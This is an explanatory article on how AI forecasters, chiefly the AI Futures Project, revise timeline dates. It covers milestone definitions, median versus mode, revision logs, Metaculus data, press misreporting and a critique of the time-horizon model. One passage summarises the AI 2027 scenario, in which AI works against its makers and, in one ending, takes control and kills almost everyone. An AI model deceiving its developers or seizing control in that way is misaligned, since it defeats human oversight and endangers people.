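# How forecasters revise their dates for advanced AI, and whether scenario forecasts can be tested

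## What is being forecast and what a median date means

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability and what will happen once it does. They include academics who answer surveys, traders on prediction markets, and a few research groups that build quantitative models. Many publish a median date, by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, and revise it as evidence comes in. Some also publish scenarios, which describe future events in a dated narrative.

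A forecaster who moves a date may have learned something, or may just be putting off a deadline that was about to pass. A long scenario will get many details wrong whatever happens, so its critics can call it refuted while its writers call it roughly right. Anyone who wants to use these forecasts therefore needs to know when a moved date is a sign of learning and what would have to happen for a scenario to count as wrong.

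The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published an unusually full record on both. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The group published a scenario, *AI 2027*, with numerical forecasts in April 2025. In December 2025 it added a computer model, the AI Futures Model, and it has revised its dates every few months since.

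### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the period that follows, from AI that can automate AI research (or at least the coding in it) to AI far beyond human ability. Forecasters estimate the length of takeoff separately because AI may begin to speed up its own development, and trends from when people did the work may not continue.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supposed that a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as a company's best programmer but much faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. They then estimated how much longer it would take to build an AI that can do the best human researcher's whole job. Their central guess was about four years if people did all the work with a fixed stock of computing power, though they allowed a 15% chance of no gap. They also guessed that the superhuman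 coder would make AI software improve five times faster, and the automated researcher 25 times faster. When they included that help in a simulation, the gap shrank to about four months.

The forecast date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. That range allows for a takeoff of anywhere from three months to more than seventy years, which is very loose, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) nonetheless describes takeoff as "at least as important to forecast" as timelines.

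### The milestones

Public discussion mostly asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. People define AGI so differently that AI Futures Project has largely stopped using it as a precise term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses a sequence of narrower milestones, each with a written test. The superhuman coder is an older milestone, defined in Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). In the tests, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results.

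| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of the computing power, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
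| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the computing power, the AI matches the research taste of a staff who are all as good as the top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
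| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

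In December 2025, the Automated Coder replaced the superhuman coder as the headline milestone. It is easier to reach because it need not be fast and cheap enough to run in the numbers required of a superhuman coder. The same revision also made the SAR milestone easier. In April 2025, a SAR had to work 30 times as fast as the best researcher and run in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. Now it only has to match what a staff of the best researchers would produce. SAR dates from 2026 therefore refer to an easier milestone than those from April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the label "AGI", which still appears in the group's charts, refers to TED-AI.

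Timelines and takeoff need separate numbers because a forecaster can expect a later start than a model does but a faster takeoff. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He distrusted the model's early dates for coding, and also thought its takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

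Older forecasts use other terms, such as "transformative AI", which means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used an analogy with the human brain to estimate how much computing power such AI would need, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Because the term is defined by impact, a very capable system that nobody used would not qualify.

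Surveys of AI researchers use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean unaided machines that outperform humans at every task. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, its median date was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That looks doubtful, because the survey's wording, as the AI Futures Project gives it, was about all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which means machines could do the work, whether or not anyone has adopted them. If machines outperform people at every task, it is hard to see which occupations would remain impossible to automate for another 69 years. A good part of the gap probably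 reflects how people respond to differently worded questions.

### A distribution over dates

A forecaster who gives a single date has usually compressed a whole spread of possibilities into it. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs about some milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
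| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027. The median is the point where the running total of the probabilities reaches 50%, which happens in 2030 (around August, if that year's 8% is spread evenly). This person can therefore consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year, that there is an even chance of it happening by 2030, and that it will probably not happen in 2027.

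The mode and the median differ because the distribution is skewed. An event that has not yet happened cannot happen before today but may be decades away, so the probability is concentrated in the near years, with a long tail into later decades. AI forecasts are also skewed because progress depends on growth in computing power and in the number of people working on AI. Lifland, answering a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, noted that both grow more slowly the further out one projects. If advanced AI has not arrived by the time growth slows, each further step takes longer.

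Real forecasts have the same shape. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

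Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians are about two years apart. The early ends of their ranges differ by only five months, but the late ends differ by forty years. Lifland takes seriously the possibility that something blocks progress for a generation and Kokotajlo mostly does not, a disagreement that can't be seen by comparing their medians alone.

### How the same beliefs give different dates

Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still publish dates years apart, most obviously because they are forecasting different milestones. In April 2025, for example, Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI.

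Two dates can also differ because one is a model's output and the other is an all-things-considered forecast, meaning a final view after adjusting the model's output by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's settings of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, so either date could fairly be reported as Lifland's forecast.

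Where the milestone has to appear also matters, though less so. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder internally, and the public might see it some months later.

Assumptions about politics make a bigger difference. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown and no large catastrophe. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not made clear whether the dates in the group's later forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdown. They then settled on dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who shares their view of the technology but expects governments to slow development would have to give a later date for when advanced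 AI will actually arrive.

Even the form of the question affects the forecast. Surveys can ask for the chance that advanced AI will arrive by a given year, or for the year by which it has a given chance of arriving. The two sets of answers should be consistent, but in surveys they are not, and Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. They do not attribute all disagreement to wording. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

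### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, presents the group's view as a story. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025, a few months at a time at first and then month by month through 2027. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean; Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, AI systems become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, China steals the leading model, and OpenBrain has superintelligence within about a year of automating its coding. Signs appear that the AI is working against its makers, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending they continue, and by 2030 the AI is in control and kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design, which works. The authors say that the scenario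 is not a recommendation: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." When they published it, 2027 was their modal year and their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025.

Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had moved to 2028, but changing the whole plot to match would have been a lot of work. Alexander suggested in the launch post that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This is compatible with calling 2027 the "most likely year". In the invented distribution above, 2027 is the most likely year, and arrival by the end of it is still faster than 80% of the possibilities.

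When the group published new dates around the turn of 2026, articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. That method would make the invented forecaster's date appear to slip by three years even though none of their beliefs had changed. The group's medians did move later during 2025, but by less than the headlines implied. They moved earlier again in 2026. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

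The date is only one of the story's claims, and every added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. Lifland pointed out on the podcast that choosing the most probable development at each step also produces an unrealistic story. If each month carries a 3% chance of some wild event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, so a story built this way contains none. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. A believable scenario therefore has to include some improbable events, and Lifland thought in hindsight that *AI 2027* probably had too few.

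This makes it harder to say what would refute the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, wrote that they had worked to fill the scenario with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and they have since scored it against events. But they were more confident in some parts than in others. Lifland said on AXRP that they had tried to put what they thought most likely into the large claims, about timing, misaligned AI and the role of government. He recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

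## How forecast dates have moved and how the changes are recorded

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a log of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians going back to 2018. The table below continues it through the group's updates of April, August and November 2026. Those updates dealt mostly with other milestones, so the second column gives the milestone for each row. A dash means the log or update gives no date in words.

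| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | AGI | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | AGI | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 (August) | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 (early in the year) | 2050 (July) |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | – | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | 2027 (January) | 2032 (December) |
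| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI, now defined as TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | **Changed:** AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
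| August 2026 | AC, at full speed | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | **Changed:** SAR, at full speed | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR, no deliberate slowdown | During 2027 | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI, no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | (same range) |

The April dates for TED-AI are an inference. The AI Futures Project wrote only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, and subtracting that from the January dates gives mid-2029 and mid-2033. A commenter on the post read July 2029 off Kokotajlo's chart, which is consistent with the first date.

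Both forecasters moved their dates decades earlier up to 2024, a few years later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The gap between their medians also shrank, from about thirty years in 2021 to about three by April 2025. Nearly all of that narrowing came from Lifland's revisions, and Lifland attributes the mid-2024 change partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had never met.

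The switch to SAR dates in November makes the size of that month's revision hard to see. Since a SAR must also be an Automated Coder, Lifland's August median for SAR cannot have been earlier than the January 2030 in the table. By November, less than three months later, it had moved to 2027, at least two years sooner. Kokotajlo's date moved less, since Lifland and colleagues report that in August he gave a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

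### Rebuilding old forecasts

Much of the log was reconstructed from old remarks. Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013, but his earliest recorded number is from 2018. It comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that pools its users' predictions, where he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The log converts this to a median year with the words "maybe means something like 2070".

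That conversion depends on what one assumes about the years after 2040. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, 30% over 22 years is about 1.6% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% around 2061. A median of 2070 requires the yearly chance to fall after 2040. The entry for early 2020 also depends on this assumption. Kokotajlo's probability of arrival by 2040 had risen to 40%, which is logged as a median of 2050, but a constant yearly chance would give 2047. The twenty-year shift between these two entries could therefore as easily be fourteen years. At the time, Kokotajlo recorded a fairly modest rise, from 30% to 40%.

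The log's next entry departs further from what Kokotajlo wrote. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return will happen by 2030", which is a different event from AGI. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the things people mean by "timelines", and it separates the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the arrival of any particular capability. The steepest drop in Kokotajlo's record, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, is therefore between an inferred median for AGI and a date for a different event. His views clearly changed a lot in 2020, but the log does not reliably show how much.

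The single AGI line also includes forecasts of other events. The November 2023 entry is Kokotajlo's median for the automation of 99% of jobs that were then fully remote, and the April 2025 entry refers to "the intelligence explosion". Lifland's 2021 entry is based on a forecast by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060. Lifland had described his own view as roughly similar. The log does leave out Lifland's 2020 forecast of 2041 for "weakly general AI", because that milestone is easier.

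Some entries in the log are based on memory. Kokotajlo's 2029 medians for 2021 and early 2022 come from later statements about what he used to think. The second statement describes his view when he joined OpenAI "in early 2022", but according to the log's next entry, he joined in late 2022 and lowered his median to 2027. The format calls for reasons, but Lifland wrote of the January 2024 change, "I forget exactly why I updated".

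The way dates are plotted can also make a forecast appear to move when it hasn't. When a forecaster gave only a year, the authors plotted it as the middle of that year, so "2035" became 2035.5. Lifland's median was "2035" in November 2025 and "Jan 2035" two months later. The graph shows this as a move six months earlier, though Lifland may not have changed his mind. The rule is reasonable and hardly matters over decades, but half a year is a large error when measuring the changes people argued about in 2025 and 2026, which were often only a year or so.

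### Running forecasts from a crowd

Metaculus questions record changes in forecasts better because people submit thousands of dated predictions to them and the questions stay the same. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly announced, meaning a single system that passes several set tests, including the maths part of an American college entrance exam and an old video game. Another asks the same about a "general" AI, which must pass harder tests. This second question opened in August 2020 and will close in 2199 unless it is resolved earlier.

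Early values for the weaker question come from press reports by The Decoder and in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Later values come from saved copies of the Metaculus pages *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, some of them kept by the Longterm Wiki. The dates in brackets mark the middle half of the crowd's distribution, which gave a 25% chance of arrival before the first date and a 25% chance after the second.

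| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| About December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027 – April 2043) |
| About February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
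| About mid-2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

In 2023 the crowd's median date was January 2026, but the question was still open in the middle of 2026. This is less of a failure than it sounds, because if events always happened before a forecaster's median dates, those dates would be too late. Over the three years, the median moved twenty months later, while the expected wait shrank from about thirty months to about fifteen.

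The crowd's median date for general AI moved in roughly the same way as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, later over the course of 2025 and then earlier in 2026. It moved 21 months earlier between the saved copies of December 2024 and February 2025, and it moved seven months in the 17 days between two copies that the Longterm Wiki kept in early 2026. Some of this movement may come from changes in who was forecasting. The question had 1,437 forecasters in the first of those copies and about 1,900 by mid-2026, so the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind. Any reasons the forecasters have given are spread over several hundred comments.

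A third Metaculus question is about how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligence. In mid-2026 the median forecast was 28.1 months, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 8 months to nearly ten years. This median can't simply be added to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI, because medians don't generally add up that way. The sum would put superintelligence at the start of 2030, ten months before the site's median date for general AI. The mismatch is also partly due to the third question having only 357 forecasters.

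Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so adding the medians gives four years. Of the nine equally likely combinations, four finish within four years and five take seven or more, so the median for the whole project is seven years. Long delays are possible in every AI forecast, so adding medians will tend to give a date that is too early.

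### Surveys and personal posts

Surveys avoid most of the trouble with shifting milestones because they put the same question to many people at once, but they are rarely run. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their survey the year before. It isn't obvious that anyone's view of the remaining work had changed that much in a year. But ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, and many respondents were probably thinking seriously about the question for the first time.

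A newer series, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The April and May 2026 survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Both groups expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. The wording had not changed, so this is fairly clear evidence that opinion moved, although the answers cannot be converted into a date for AGI.

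In the same wave, respondents forecast when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The month in which people gave these dates matters, because opinion can shift quickly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how its host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time the video came out, opinion had started to move back towards earlier dates.

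One person writing dated posts can react faster and can explain the change. In August 2022, for example, Cotra published a two-year update that moved the 2020 report's median from 2050 to about 2040 for much the same milestone, and explained why. Lifland lists this update as a possible reason for moving to 2038.

In January 2026 Cotra made predictions that were easier to check, about what AI would and would not be able to do by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reviewed ten of them with five months left. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete already looked too cautious. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. This seemed plainly wrong at first, after AI proved a run of theorems, but was more ambiguous on a closer look. A new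 median alone would not have shown any of this. The disadvantage is that Cotra's record has a new median only when Cotra writes one down.

Even a well-documented entry can depend on another person's post. Kokotajlo's date for August 2025, the end of 2029, comes from a message in which he recommended an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and mentioned that his own number was in one of its footnotes. The analysis is probably *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had seen decent arguments that AI might be able to do eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. It could not, even though the length of task it could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress was therefore some 50% faster than its long-run rate, but slower than those arguments had suggested. Someone who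 saw only the later date in Kokotajlo's log might well conclude that AI progress had slowed down.

### The press reports of January 2026

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025 and announced that the model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than its predecessor's. This prompted a round of news stories about a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

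The AI Futures Project listed the errors by outlet in its correction. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a date from the new model's website and implied that the new date was Kokotajlo's view. But the site showed the results of Lifland's settings by default, as noted in a corner of the page. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with medians that Kokotajlo had given in a tweet. Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had once been confident about 2027, which it never was.

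The date on the website came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median value. It was not the model's median, which is found by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random and taking the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. The two dates can differ a good deal, for the same reason that the two-stage project above takes seven years rather than four.

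On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of about three and a half years. More than half of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast had happened by August 2025, four months before the new model appeared. Newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but they got the size and timing of the changes wrong and misreported whose forecasts they were.

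Lifland's date for coding moved by less than the model's did. In April 2025 the older model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland did not trust it and gave 2030. When the new model gave a later date, his own was already partway between the two. If a forecaster has been correcting for an old model's faults, treating the difference between the two models' dates as the change in the forecaster's own view will usually exaggerate that change.

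The group is partly to blame. It conceded that the comparison was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It had put a year in the scenario's title, and Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the modal year only more than seven months after publication. In January 2026, a reporter would have found the old mode and the new model output much more easily than two comparable numbers. The group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

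### The change to a conditional forecast

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began basing all its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it previously "hadn't thought much about this".

A hypothetical forecaster thinks that, at full speed, some milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 67% chance by the end of 2032. She also thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it well past 2032. Her overall chance of arrival by the end of 2032 is then three-quarters of 67%, or about 50%. Her median is therefore the end of 2032 if she forecasts what will actually happen, and the end of 2029 if she forecasts development at full speed. Switching from the first kind of forecast to the second would move her published date three years earlier, even if her beliefs hadn't changed.

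Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Any forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown before August would have moved to a somewhat earlier date just by dropping that allowance. Since the record does not show which forecasters had made the allowance, there is no way to correct the earlier entries. The group also edited its supplementary material to match the new rule, so a reader today could easily assume that the rule had always applied.

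The change also makes Kokotajlo's dates harder to compare with those on Metaculus. Forecasters there predict when a system will be announced, so they must account for what governments might do. A gap between the crowd's date and Kokotajlo's may now come partly from different views about politics.

Still, there are good reasons for the new rule. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and an official deciding whether to order one needs to know what would happen without it. A date that already allowed for the official's decision would be of little use. Keeping a guess about politics out of the number also makes it easier to argue about the technology. The drawback is that a government slowdown would leave the forecast untested, since the world it describes would not have come about.

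### What a usable entry contains

Readers of the AI Futures Project's updates have asked for more than a list of medians. One commented on the January correction that it would be more interesting to learn where the forecasters disagreed with their past selves. Lifland replied "Fair enough" and pointed to the reasons in his part of the log. Another reader, commenting on the April update, asked to see how the full probability distributions had changed over time.

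The second request matters because a forecaster's probabilities can change a lot while the median barely moves. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's probabilities for the Automated Coder were overconfident, at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut them to 60% and 80%. This doubled the chance that the milestone is not reached by January 2035, from about 10% to 20%, but a log of medians would barely show the change.

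Stated reasons help readers judge small changes in forecast dates. A commenter on the April update, who also makes forecasts, first placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After rechecking the numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both milestones, and remarked that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a careful forecaster's dates can move that much on a second look at the same evidence, readers should probably disregard a shift of a few months that comes with no reason.

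An entry that others can use later needs the date of the forecast, the milestone, the statistic (including whether it is a model's output or a final judgement), the full probability distribution, any condition attached to the forecast, and the reason. Lifland's forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes all of this, while Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 includes very little of it.

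| | Kokotajlo, November 2020 | Lifland, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | Month only | 16 August 2026 |
| Milestone | "Point of no return", logged as AGI | Automated Coder |
| Statistic | "Something like" a 50% chance by 2030 | All-things-considered median of January 2030 |
| Distribution | None | 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070, with the full curve online |
| Condition | None stated | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
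| Reason | None in the log | Later than the model's date, to allow for its undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data |

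## How a model turns measurements into a date

Most of the dates that the AI Futures Project has published since April 2025 started as the output of a model. The models differ in their details, but a forecaster who builds one goes through the same six steps:

1. Choose an indicator of AI ability that has been rising fairly steadily.
2. Estimate its present value and how fast it is growing.
3. Decide what value it will have when the milestone arrives.
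4. Extend the trend until it reaches that value.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to get a spread of dates.
6. Adjust the result by judgement for whatever the model leaves out.

Forecasters use measurements mainly in the second step. Nobody can measure the value needed in the third step yet, because no AI has reached the milestone, and forecasters disagree about the shape of the trend in the fourth.

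### Extending the time-horizon trend

Until August 2026 the group's main indicator was the time horizon, which METR measures. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person takes. METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast started from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

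METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T₀)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and T₀ is the doubling time.

They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so even Jurkovic's figure is about eight times as long.

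Both forecasters gave substantial weight to a second, "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes T₀, the second 0.9T₀, the third 0.81T₀, and so on. The time for n doublings is therefore

T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T₀/0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long each trend takes to rise from a 15-minute horizon, counting a work-year as 2,000 hours.

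| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast on the plain exponential but less than eight on the superexponential, which helps explain why both still got a median of 2027.

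The full model also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released, and sped up progress to account for AI's help with research. Lifland gave each of the two trends a 45% probability and the remaining 10% to a trend in which each doubling takes longer than the last.

The same forecast contained a second model, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks. The forecasters then guessed how long AI would need to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as handling very large codebases or working without tests to check the result. Lifland's median date was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch thought most of the obstacles would take longer to overcome, and their median was 2032.

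### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, mainly about the time-horizon version. The AI Futures Project answered in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

One of titotal's objections follows from the formula. The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever AI can do today. Suppose that AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter. The plain exponential would then need 36 more doublings, which would take more than thirteen years. On the superexponential, the horizon still becomes infinite after 45 months and reaches Lifland's ten years only eight months later than before, which does make the forecast look broken.

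The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. It argued that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a weaker AI should start further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower. By this rule, if a model starts from one minute, the first doubling takes about 6.8 months, and the infinite horizon comes 23 months later.

That is a good answer about the starting horizon, but it doesn't explain the 10%, which greatly affects the result. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, compared with 30 months at 15%. Lifland later estimated how much easier doublings get, without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. He got about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He found no comparably simple curve that fitted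 both, and used 8% as the median in the next model.

METR's researchers had themselves made a better argument for some kind of superexponential trend. An AI that can do everything expert humans can do, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon at that rate. If such an AI arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But the argument leaves open when the faster growth would begin, and the trend could stay close to exponential until shortly before that AI arrives. The group's best guess was that the change would be more gradual, and it said it should have given the superexponential trend a probability above 45%.

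titotal suspected that the recent speed-up in METR's data was a blip, or a move to a faster exponential. The group agreed that the data were weak evidence and said that it relied more on the conceptual argument. A more recent analysis, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, concludes that superexponential growth is already well under way for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because AI can keep noticing its mistakes and recovering from them. That is some support for the group's view, though an engineer's job also includes plenty of work that is hard to check.

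titotal also ran the model backwards, and here found a plain mistake. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, rising from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 (on Lifland's inputs) with a superhuman coder. For earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. Lifland had intended to interpolate on the multiplier minus one, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated on the multiplier itself and gave 3.06. Correcting this alone moved the model's median nine months later.

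The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After it dealt with all the faults they found and a few it found itself, the median of the time-horizon model with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also apologised for a widely shared graph of the trend, which did not come from the model and contained a separate coding error.

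They still disagreed about whether the model was worth using. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on a model unless strong theory or a good match to past data supports it. The group answered that people cannot avoid relying on some guess about AI (someone deciding whether to go to law school is already making one), and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. But it accepted titotal's demonstration that many different curves fit the past data and give very different forecasts. The choice of curve is therefore one of the model's main assumptions.

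### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

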